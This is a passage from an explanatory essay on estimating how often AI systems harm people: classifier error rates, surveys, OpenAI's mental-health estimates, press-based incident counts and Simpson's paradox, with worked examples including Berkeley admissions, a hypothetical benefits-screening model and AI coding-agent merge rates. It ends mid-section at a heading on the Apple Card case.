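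Measuring specificity that precisely requires a large sample. If staff run the classifier on 1,000 conversations they know to be harmless, they should expect two false alarms. That result would be compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 99.3% to 99.98%, so the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 0.3%. To measure specificity to within 0.02 percentage points, they would need around 190,000 harmless conversations.

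#### Having people check the flags

A cheaper method is to have people check a random sample of the flagged conversations. The share that turn out to be real is the classifier's precision, and then

> true rate = flagged share × precision ÷ sensitivity

or 0.29% × 31% ÷ 90%, which is again 0.1%. Checking 1,000 flagged conversations would put the result between about 0.09% and 0.11%, as long as the sensitivity is right and the reviewers make few mistakes. The operator no longer needs to know the specificity at all.

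Sensitivity is then hard to measure, because staff have to find the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. In the example, only ten of the 99,710 unflagged conversations are harmful, or about one in 10,000. Staff can find more of them by reading extra conversations that the classifier almost flagged, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They will still miss any kind of harm that the classifier can't detect at all.

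Testers can also stage conversations themselves, so that they already know the content. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parental alert arrived. If the alerts were switched on and the tests were independent, 13 failures out of 13 would put the chance of an alert below about 21%, with 95% confidence.

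OpenAI disputes that the alerts were on. Its spokesperson said that account linking can take hours to take effect and that most of the tests may have finished before it did, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on Reuters. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Planted cases can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is, since testers may write more explicitly than a real teenager would.

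#### From conversations to users

False flags inflate a rate per user more than a rate per conversation. If each user has 20 harmless conversations in a week and the classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of conversations, independently of one another, an operator that counts everyone with a flagged conversation will report that about 4% of users were affected even though nobody was. In practice the errors probably cluster, since someone writing a crime novel may trigger the classifier every day, and clustering would lower the figure. An operator that publishes a rate per user should therefore measure the classifier's errors per user too.

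### Surveying random users

A survey can detect harms that don't appear in the logs, such as an injury or a lost friendship. It misses harms that people don't recognise, and it misses people who have quit unless the operator contacts former users.

Non-response can also bias the estimate. Suppose an operator invites 100,000 users, 5,000 answer, and 250 of those report a harm. The survey rate is 5%. If harmed people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true rate among those invited would be about 2.6%. If they were half as likely, because they were fed up with the product, it would be about 9.5%. Inviting more people doesn't remove this bias, but comparing respondents' logs with non-respondents' may reveal some of the differences between the two groups.

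Surveys are also poor at measuring very rare harms, for the same reason that classifiers are. If the true rate is 0.1% and 1% of unaffected people tick the wrong box through carelessness or misunderstanding, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the reported cases will be mistakes. Asking those who tick the box to describe what happened is an easy way to catch some of these mistakes.

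### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The largest published example of such measurement is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed definitions of three kinds of worrying conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how often each kind occurred in real use. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

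| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied people per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. The figures in the suicide row can't be compared this way, because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally.

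Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added the three groups to get nearly 3 million people. That is too many, because OpenAI says some users appear in more than one group. The true total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they barely overlap.

The larger uncertainty is how often the detection was wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. But it didn't publish the sensitivity or specificity of its methods, or explain whether it had corrected for them. At such low rates, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce the whole 0.01% for psychosis and mania from false alarms alone. But many people in a crisis never mention it to a chatbot, so the true figures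 could be well above or well below the published ones.

All three figures include distress that ChatGPT didn't cause, and comparing them with background rates of illness can't separate it out. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is a yearly rate for one age group in one country, and it includes thoughts that people may never have typed, so the lower weekly figure of 0.15% doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy.

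Some clinicians worry that averaging over all users understates the danger. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Clinicians told the newspaper that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable. The clinicians were responding to Sam Altman's earlier remark about "a very small percentage" of users, but their objection also applies to the estimates. If all the signs of psychosis and mania came from that group, and the group made up the same share of ChatGPT's users, the weekly rate within it would be about 0.5% to 1.4%, or 7 to 20 times the published figure.

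OpenAI also estimated that, in real use, replies that fell short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common since the August version of GPT-5. Without the starting rate, nobody can tell how common bad replies still were, because a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so the remaining 8% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any such figure can be.

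Platformer hoped new data within six months to a year would show whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, gave a new count of 900 million weekly users and described tests that simulate long conversations, but contained no new rates. Applying the old percentages would give 630,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million in each of the other groups. There is little reason to trust those estimates, since both the model and its users had changed.

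OpenAI has warned that any new rates it publishes may not be comparable with the old ones, because its definitions and methods keep changing. It could solve most of this problem by running the old and new methods on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results.

### Meta's two ways of counting

Meta publishes an estimate of what it calls prevalence, the share of content views that are of material breaking its rules. Prevalence is usually a small fraction of 1%. In the Instagram survey by Arturo Béjar's team, 13% of under-16s reported unwanted sexual advances over seven days, but that figure is a share of people rather than views.

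Even when a small share of views are harmful, a large share of users can encounter harm because each user sees many posts. Suppose 0.05% of views on a platform are of harmful posts, and a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. If every view carries the same independent risk, 63% of such teenagers will see at least one harmful post each week, though the platform could truthfully say that 99.95% of views were fine.

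But the two measures also count different things. Prevalence leaves out anything unwelcome that the rules allow, and because it counts only views of posts, it also misses advances made in private messages. In the survey, users decide what was unwanted, and some will remember an event from two weeks ago as having happened last week. Béjar has argued that the company's rule-based measure misses most of what young people experience as harm. US states that sued Meta in 2023 alleged that it misled the public by publishing low prevalence figures when its own survey showed much more harm.

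Prevalence helps a team judge how well its filters remove forbidden posts. For a parent who wants to know how likely a child is to have a bad experience, the survey is much closer to the right measure, despite its flaws. Publishing both for the same harm, age group and week would be even more informative.

### Press records compared with mandatory reports

Researchers outside a company can't sample its logs, so they often count incidents reported in the news. California offers a rare chance to check this method, because companies that test driverless cars on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total miles each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports, month by month, with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based on press reports.

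The press count and the number of collisions were only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the press count accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Shifting the press records by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

For each source, the researchers also used a formula to assign each month to one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting kappa of 0.062 is barely above 0, which would mean no agreement beyond chance.

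The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, shows how press coverage can give the wrong idea of a trend. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company suspended operations, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet incidents in the press database rose slightly over the following six months.

Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the comparison. The formula labels any month without a press incident "no evidenced occurrence", and 46 of the 85 months received that label. The collision reports never received it, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months, agreement between the phases was better but still poor, at about a third compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance.

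The two sources also cover different events. The collision reports come only from California, but the press incidents come from several places and aren't all crashes. The three with the highest severity rating in the database include a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The period is also uncertain, because the researchers describe it as 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

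Editors' choices also affect the count. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors can log near-identical harms as "variants" of a known incident, and that one entry may have to cover thousands of people, as with the Dutch families accused of benefit fraud. A single database entry can therefore represent harm to one person or to ten thousand.

An incident rate is informative only if its numerator and denominator cover the same activity. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 press incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, but the miles were all driven in California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The rate appeared to fall between December 2020 and November 2024, while the raw count stayed flat. The researchers take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects wider deployment more than rising risk. That is plausible, but the fall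 could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

#### The case for expert reading

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts can recover the level of risk from press records, but formulas can't. They reason that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of crashes mostly depends on how far the cars drive. An expert should therefore look for signs that a company has entered or left the market. From the press reports, they picked out a Waymo car's collision with a bus in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that injured several people, and the Cruise dragging incident. According to the abstract, expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

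Anyone who read the coverage in October 2023 would have known that Cruise had stopped driving and would have expected fewer crashes, but a formula that only counted incidents would have shown more.

The exercise is a weak test of expert judgement, though. The paper describes no independent panel. The researchers appear to have done the reading themselves when they already had the collision data, and they never scored their judgements as they had scored the formula's. The dates of the events they chose also don't match the breaks in the collision data especially well. The nearest breaks their statistical method found were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the Cruise events, and the Waymo crash happened before the comparison period began.

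A bigger problem is that the reading depends on assuming that cars don't become more dangerous. An expert who assumes this can't discover that a software update has made them more dangerous, which is what a regulator would want to know. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reading identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. A fairer test would be to give the press records to several experts who had never seen the collision reports, ask each to date the changes in risk, and score their answers against the rate of collisions per mile.

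## Checking whether an overall rate hides or reverses a group difference

An accurate harm rate can mislead an operator who uses it to compare groups. If one group brings a system mostly easy tasks and another brings mostly hard ones, their overall rates reflect the tasks as well as how the system treats each group. In the extreme case, known as Simpson's paradox, the group with the higher overall rate has the lower rate within every category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

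### The Berkeley admissions figures

The best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the decisions department by department in 1975 and found no significant differences between the sexes. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. (Many retellings add that somebody sued the university, but the lawsuit appears to be a legend.)

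The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces textbook figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
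| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. The 15-point gap in the bottom row therefore doesn't reflect what happened inside the departments. This isn't a strict case of Simpson's paradox, because C and E admitted a slightly higher share of men than women.

Standardisation removes the effect of the different mixes by applying the same mix to both groups:

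> standardised rate = sum over categories of (the group's rate in that category × that category's share of everyone)

The University of Pennsylvania page uses all 4,526 applicants as the common mix and gets standardised admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. The four-point advantage for women comes entirely from department A, where the admission rate for 108 women is given the weight of all 933 applicants. Without A, both standardised rates would be about 33%. A standardised rate can depend heavily on one small cell, so it should always appear next to the table it came from.

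### A benefits agency's model

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to screen claims, and a later audit finds the valid claims the model rejected. This invented table includes only valid claims.

| Claim type | English claims | Wrongly rejected | Spanish claims | Wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 20,000 | 400 (2%) | 18,000 | 540 (3%) |
| Complex | 80,000 | 8,000 (10%) | 2,000 | 300 (15%) |
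| All | 100,000 | 8,400 (8.4%) | 20,000 | 840 (4.2%) |

Spanish speakers look half as likely as English speakers to lose a valid claim overall, but they are 1.5 times as likely to lose one within each claim type. The overall rates reverse the difference because 90% of Spanish claims are simple and 80% of English claims are complex, and the model makes far more mistakes on complex claims in either language.

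Of the 120,000 claims, 31.7% are simple and 68.3% are complex. Applying that mix to both groups gives

> English: 31.7% × 2% + 68.3% × 10% = 7.5%
>
> Spanish: 31.7% × 3% + 68.3% × 15% = 11.2%

The ratio is now 1.5, as it is within each claim type. The gap is 3.7 percentage points with the combined mix, 4.2 with the English mix and 1.4 with the Spanish mix, so its size depends on which mix the agency chooses. The 7.5% and 11.2% rates are hypothetical, so counting people helps show the scale. If the model had treated Spanish claims as it treated English ones, it would have wrongly rejected 560 of them instead of 840, which means 280 people had valid claims rejected because of the unequal treatment.

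A reversal can happen only if a category is related to both group membership and the harm. Category rates can also rule one out because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a group's overall rate always lies between its lowest and highest category rates. If the model had wrongly rejected at least 11% of each type of Spanish claim, no mix of claims could have made Spanish speakers look better off than English speakers, whose highest rate for either type was 10%.

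Full reversals are probably uncommon. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which they occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables, though real data can be divided in many more ways than a simulated table. Partial masking requires much less coincidence. If half of the Spanish claims had been complex, the overall rates would have been 9.0% for Spanish and 8.4% for English, and the agency might have dismissed a 50% difference in risk as too small to matter.

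### Correcting for reporting doesn't correct for the mix

Suppose that 40% of wrongly rejected Spanish speakers report the error, perhaps because a community group helps them, but only 5% of wrongly rejected English speakers do. The agency receives 336 true reports from Spanish speakers and 420 from English speakers, so Spanish speakers file 44% of these reports while making 17% of the claims.

Correcting for Spanish speakers' greater readiness to report recovers only the overall rates. Dividing each group's reports by its reporting probability gives 336 ÷ 0.4 = 840 harms and 420 ÷ 0.05 = 8,400. These counts are exactly right, but they only reproduce the overall rates of 4.2% and 8.4%. The formula that links report shares to relative risk also recovers only the overall comparison.

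This table shows the ratio of the Spanish figure to the English figure, assuming that people are equally likely to report simple and complex cases.

| | All claims together | Within each claim type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports per claim, as received | 4 | 12 |
| Harms per claim, corrected for reporting | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the bottom right cell, where the reports are both corrected and stratified, shows how the model treats similar claims. The disparity looks eight times as large as it is if the reports are stratified but not corrected, and it reverses if they are corrected but not stratified.

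The raw complaints correctly suggested that the model treated Spanish speakers worse, but they would have suggested this even if it had treated both languages identically. In that case, 560 Spanish speakers would have lost valid claims and 224 would have complained, which is still 2.7 times as many reports per claim as from English speakers. So the complaints were a good reason to investigate, and the agency would have been wrong to close the matter once it had "adjusted for over-reporting".

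### Whether to adjust for claim type

So far the example has assumed that the stratified comparison is the right one, but the table alone can't establish that. Pearl (2013) explains in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that identical numbers can require opposite conclusions, depending on how they arose. Suppose patients who take a drug do worse overall than those who don't, but better within each of two categories. If the categories are men and women, the drug can't have affected which category a patient is in, so the comparison within each sex shows its effect. If the categories are high and low blood pressure after treatment, the drug may have harmed patients by raising their blood pressure. Comparing patients within each category would then leave out that harm, and the overall comparison would be correct.

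Pearl's test for a single factor, the back-door criterion, has two parts. The factor must not be a result of whatever is under study, and holding it fixed must block every route by which an outside cause could create a misleading association. Checking either part requires knowledge of how the data were produced, which the table alone doesn't provide.

In the benefits example, Spanish speakers may have applied for a different benefit, one with a short form. If so, claim type is a background difference and the agency should stratify by it.

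But the claims may have been much alike when they arrived, and the agency's own intake software may have labelled them differently. If the English form has a free-text box that triggers the label "complex", the software sends English speakers to a track with five times the error rate. English speakers then lose valid claims twice as often because of the agency's intake system, and stratifying by track would hide this. The model would still treat Spanish claims more harshly on each track, so the agency would have two faults to fix.

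Stratifying can also make a disparity disappear. Suppose the software labels 80% of Spanish claims complex and 20% of equally straightforward English ones, and the model then rejects 2% of valid claims labeled simple and 10% of those labeled complex in either language. Spanish speakers lose 8.4% of their valid claims and English speakers lose 3.6%. An agency that stratified by claim type would find equal rates for both languages within each type and wrongly clear itself, because its own software had assigned those types unfairly.

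#### Which question the comparison answers

The Berkeley case complicates the rule about results. An applicant's sex probably influenced which department they chose, so department was a result of sex, yet most people think it was right to adjust for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resolves this by separating two questions: whether the departments treated men and women differently, and whether being a woman lowered a person's chances by any route. Comparing applicants to the same department answers the first question but not the second, because it leaves out the effect of women being steered towards crowded departments.

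The same applies to an employer who rejects a Black candidate for lacking a qualification that earlier discrimination prevented the candidate from getting. By holding qualifications fixed, we can assess this employer's conduct, but not the full disadvantage the candidate faced because of race. An analyst therefore has to decide whose conduct to assess before choosing what to adjust for, as New York's financial regulator had to when it investigated complaints about the Apple Card.

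#### Hidden differences within a category

Even for the narrower question, adjusting for department may not be enough. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that some unrecorded factor could have influenced both where people applied and whether they got in. For example, if women applied to a technical department only when they were exceptionally well prepared, equal admission rates there would suggest bias against them. Similarly, if Spanish speakers file complex claims only when a caseworker helps them, their paperwork may be better than average, and equal rejection rates would suggest that the model was biased against them.

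Bhadane and colleagues asked what the Berkeley data can establish if such hidden factors are possible. For each department, their test takes the share of all male applicants who applied there and got in, and the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were refused, then adds the two results. A sum above 1 would rule out every explanation without discrimination, given the paper's other assumptions. The sums for the six departments are well below 1, so the data can be explained either with or without discrimination. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from the available data.

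That verdict is less informative than it sounds, because the test is extremely lenient. The largest sum in the table above is about 0.32. If all six departments had admitted every man and no women, the largest sum would have been 0.44, and the test would still have returned "undecidable". Because the test sets no limit on the effects of hidden factors, almost any admissions record has some innocent explanation, however far-fetched.

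Unlike Berkeley, the agency can run its decisions again. It could have translators put the 2,000 complex Spanish claims into English and submit both versions to the model. If the model rejects 15% of the Spanish versions and 10% of the English ones, the claimants' circumstances can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both versions. Translators may tidy up a badly written claim, so the agency should also translate some English claims into Spanish. To test the labelling, it would also have to send both versions through the intake software.

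When an experiment isn't possible, analysts usually try several adjustments and see whether the answer changes. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) does this for a deployed system that reviews requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance. The main analysis includes all the controls, and further analyses add one control at a time, such as age or the clinical protocol, to see whether a single factor explains a disparity. The evaluation limits its claims to cases that reviewers had examined and to patients whose documents showed their demographic group.

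Stable results are reassuring, but adding more controls doesn't guarantee a better answer. Pearl describes a study in which students who smoke appear to get higher grades than those who don't. They appear to get lower grades after the analyst adjusts for age, and higher grades again after the analyst also adjusts for parents' income. He constructs a model in which the correct answer alternates between the adjusted and unadjusted figures with each added factor.

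### A reversal in the records of AI coding agents

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents a near-complete reversal in an evaluation of AI coding agents. These agents write changes to software and submit them as "pull requests", which a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Across 33,596 pull requests from five agents, maintainers merged 53.8% of those that credited a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of the rest. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that human help made the work worse.

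| Agent | Share crediting a co-author | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

For four of the five agents, co-authored requests succeeded more often. Codex produced 65% of all requests, had a high success rate and almost never credited a co-author, so the overall comparison was mostly between Codex and the other agents. Codex's own co-authored requests did slightly worse, so the reversal didn't hold for every agent. Only the gaps for Copilot and Devin were too large to attribute to chance.

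Devin's gap also shrank, from 33.5 percentage points to 1.6, when Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same project. Copilot's gap was still 36.2 points, but many of its requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts containing a single commit, or saved change. Among Copilot requests with several commits, the gap fell to 4.8 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Only 38 of those requests had no co-author, so the study could have missed a real effect of 20 points.

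The paper treats the number of commits as a distortion to remove, which is reasonable for abandoned drafts. But someone who joins a piece of work adds commits of their own, so the number may partly be a result of the help. In that case, adjusting for it removes some of the benefit being measured, just as adjusting for blood pressure would remove some of the drug's benefit.

A larger follow-up suggests that leaving out a dominant source doesn't necessarily make the overall rate reliable. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, examined 71,677 pull requests from six agents. Co-authored requests did 21.8 points worse overall, but 23.7 points better once the researchers left out Codex. The second figure still averages very different agents. Copilot and Devin had large positive gaps, Claude Code's was about zero, and Cursor's was 10.6 points negative,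 so neither total would be useful to a team that uses Cursor. In the smaller dataset, Cursor's gap had been slightly positive.

An average can also hide a decline without reversing any comparison between groups. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models to avoid gender bias and tested them on questions about nine kinds of bias. Overall accuracy rose for every kind. But half of the questions gave too little information for an answer, so the right choice was something like "not answerable". On those questions, accuracy fell for physical appearance in all three models, and for disability and sexual orientation in one.

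Larger gains on the clear questions offset the losses on the ambiguous ones in the overall accuracy rate. The paper connects this to Simpson's paradox, but it is closer to ordinary averaging, since accuracy on the clear questions did improve. The losses still matter because stereotypes show up on this test when a model chooses a person even though the facts don't identify anyone.

### When people start using a system for riskier things

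The same arithmetic applies to comparisons over time. Suppose an operator replaces its chatbot with a model that halves the harm rate in every kind of use, while medical conversations grow from 10% to 50% of the total.

| Use | Old model: share of use | Old model: harm rate | New model: share of use | New model: harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday | 90% | 0.10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Medical | 10% | 2.00% | 50% | 1.00% |
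| All | 100% | 0.29% | 100% | 0.525% |

Harms per million conversations rise from 2,900 to 5,250, so users would be right to say that the chatbot is hurting more people. The operator would also be right to say that the new model is safer, because its rate standardised to the old mix of conversations is 1,450 per million, half the old model's rate.

Whether the operator should be reassured by that depends on why the mix changed. Pearl proves that if an action raises the chance of an outcome in every category, it must also raise the overall chance, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the categories. The same holds for an action that lowers the chance. If medical use was growing anyway, the new model prevented a lot of harm. If people turned to the chatbot for medical advice because the operator promoted the new model as a health adviser, the extra harm is partly a consequence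 of the launch. To judge the net effect, we would also need to know what those people would otherwise have done, since some would have asked a doctor and others nobody.

The membership of a category can also change while its name stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which US school students' average verbal score on a college admission test rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but fell within every grade band from A+ to C. Teachers had begun grading more generously, so the best B students of 1992 would have been weak A students in 2002, and their move lowered the average in both bands. Similarly, an operator that changes how it labels conversations as "medical" could make its model look worse, or better, in every category without changing any of the model's answers. Relabelling a sample of old conversations with the new method would show whether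 this had happened.

### Small groups and intersections

Stratifying makes comparisons fairer but leaves fewer people in each one. Suppose 400 of the agency's 20,000 Spanish claims come from people with disabilities, and the model wrongly rejects 14% of those claims, compared with 4% of the rest. The overall Spanish rate is still 4.2%. The rate for all disabled claimants might not show the problem either, if most of them speak English and fare no worse than average. The agency would find it only by checking Spanish claims from people with disabilities as their own group.

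Subgroups defined by more than one characteristic quickly become small. Say that 40 of those claims are complex, and the model wrongly rejects six of them, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%, so the true risk could be below the 10% that English speakers face on complex claims, or nearly three times as high. If the true rate is 15%, a standard test on 40 claims will detect that it exceeds 10% only about one time in seven. The agency would need more than 300 claims for an 80% chance of detecting it.

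A finding of "no significant difference" often means very little. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, points out that the result looks the same whether there is no disparity or the smallest group is too small to show one. *CompanionBench* (2026), which ranks 28 AI systems on emotional companionship, attributes the lower agreement between rankings in some subgroups to small samples. That is a sensible explanation, since the smallest subgroup had 19 simulated users, but a real difference in a group that small would be just as hard to recognise. An agency should publish the confidence interval, or the smallest disparity it could have detected, with the test result.

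An average over all cases mostly reflects the largest groups. *MixDPO* (2026) measured how well a language model trained on human preferences matched people with different levels of education. The model tended to match under-represented groups less well than the average suggested. Weighting every group equally only partly corrected this, and it can also let a few noisy cases shift the total, as happened with Berkeley's department A.

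#### The objection from disability

Some advocates for people with disabilities object to this whole approach, arguing that statistical tests lead organisations to dismiss disabled people's experiences as anecdotes, or as differences too small to act on, so the harm continues. The calculation above supports them, because with 40 claims the agency would usually find no significant difference even though the model was wrongly rejecting 50% more claims than it should.

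"People with disabilities" includes blind people who use screen readers, people whose speech a voice system can't follow, and people whose work history has gaps because of illness. Even with more data, a system can fail one of these groups completely while the average for all disabled users looks normal.

Even when a sample is too small to give a reliable rate, staff can still find out what happened to the people in it. With 40 claims, they can read every file and establish that the model wrongly rejected six people, why it did so, and what those people are owed. If one of them says the form discarded her answers when she used a screen reader, a tester can check that in an afternoon, and can confirm a repeatable fault without a significance test. But the six cases can't establish that disabled Spanish speakers face a higher risk than others, so advocates who want to make that claim need a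 comparison.

#### The danger of searching many subgroups

An agency may respond to these warnings by checking every combination of groups. Four languages, five age bands, three categories of disability and two sexes make 120 combinations. Even if the model treats all of them identically, tests at the usual 5% level will flag about six. Dong, Cai and Zhao show that reversals can also arise by chance, so an analyst who divides the data in enough ways may well find a division that makes an unwelcome result disappear.

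The betting test that Dai and colleagues proposed for reports lets one person belong to several overlapping groups, so it can test intersections directly. It limits false alarms by requiring stronger evidence when there are more groups. This makes real differences harder to detect, mainly in small groups. In the group with 40 complex claims, a single test against a rate of 10% would raise an alarm at nine wrongful rejections. With a simple correction for 120 tests, it would take 13, about a third of the group's claims. If the true rate were 15%, the chance of reaching 13 would be under 1%.

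User reports can help by narrowing the search. If several complaints describe trouble with complex claims from disabled Spanish speakers, the agency has a reason to test that one group, and a single planned test doesn't need the correction for 120 tests. As with replaying a conversation, the test should leave out the cases that prompted it and use new ones, such as the next quarter's claims. Before testing, the agency should also decide on the group, the claim types and the size of disparity that would matter. If the group is too small for even one test to be informative, the agency would do better to read all of the group's files.

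## Explaining why reports and statistics disagree

Complaints and a measured rate can conflict even after an analyst has carefully checked both, usually because they describe different things. Seven checks cover most of the possible explanations. The order matters because estimating how many people failed to complain about one version of a chatbot doesn't help if the rate came from another version.

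| Check | Finding that would settle it |
| --- | --- |
| Same version, period and population | The rate agrees with the complaints once staff recalculate it for the version, weeks and users concerned |
| Same harm | Staff apply the statistic's definition to the complaints, and most would not count |
| Same unit | The gap disappears when both figures are per user, or both per conversation |
| Uneven reporting | The share of known victims who complain varies enough between periods or groups to explain the gap |
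| Averaging over groups | The rate is high in the group, or the kind of use, that the complaints come from |
| Too few events to detect | A calculation shows that the study would often have missed a harm as common as the complaints suggest |
| Mistaken belief about what the system did | Logs show that the system didn't do what people reported, or that someone else did it |

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers a million questions a month. Audits in spring and autumn both find a wrong dose in about 0.02% of answers, or 200 a month, but complaints about doses have risen from 10 a month to 50.

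The autumn audit may have sampled the website in early September, but most of the complaints concern a version that reached the phone app two weeks later. Auditing that version in the app would show whether this explains the disagreement. If 0.1% of that version's answers contain a wrong dose, the earlier audit was accurate but out of date.

The auditors may also mark a dose wrong only if it contradicts the drug's leaflet, while parents are complaining that the chatbot gave the correct adult dose for a child. Staff can check this by mixing the 50 answers parents complained about with ordinary answers and giving them all to the auditors. If the auditors pass 45 of the 50, the audit and the complaints concern different harms.

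The two figures may also use different units, with the pharmacy counting answers and a patients' group counting people. If the average customer asks 30 questions a month and nobody gets two wrong doses, the pharmacy's figure of wrong doses in 0.02% of answers matches the group's finding that about one member in 170 was affected in a month.

To test for uneven reporting, the pharmacy needs a list of known victims, such as customers whose wrong dose a pharmacist caught at the counter. If 5% of them complained in spring and 25% in autumn, after the app gained a complaint button, the higher reporting rate is enough to explain the fivefold rise in complaints.

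The average could stay steady even if results improved for most customers and got much worse for those who write in Polish. The auditors would have to calculate the rate for those customers separately, and compare similar kinds of question so that differences in the mix of questions don't mislead them (Simpson's paradox).

The audit may also be too small to show a real increase. If the rate of wrong doses has risen fivefold, auditors should expect five in 5,000 answers instead of one, but they would still find two or fewer about one time in eight.

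Finally, customers may blame the chatbot for a dose that their doctor changed, which would be visible in the logs. This check comes last because an operator will be tempted to start with it. Operators can also be wrong about what their own systems did.

Several explanations may apply at once. If the new button only doubled the probability of reporting, the analyst still has to explain the remaining factor of 2.5 in the fivefold rise.

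### Apple Card and the spouses' credit limits

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally own jointly what they acquire during the marriage. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received far better terms than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that approved applicants and set their terms, reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

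The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a review of several thousand pages of records, interviews with people who had complained, and a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The analysis used regression to estimate the difference between men's and women's results while holding other factors fixed. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of unlawful "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking policy produces unequal results.

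It also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had sent the regulator a discrimination complaint. In every case the bank could point to factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its written policy.

#### How both sides could be right

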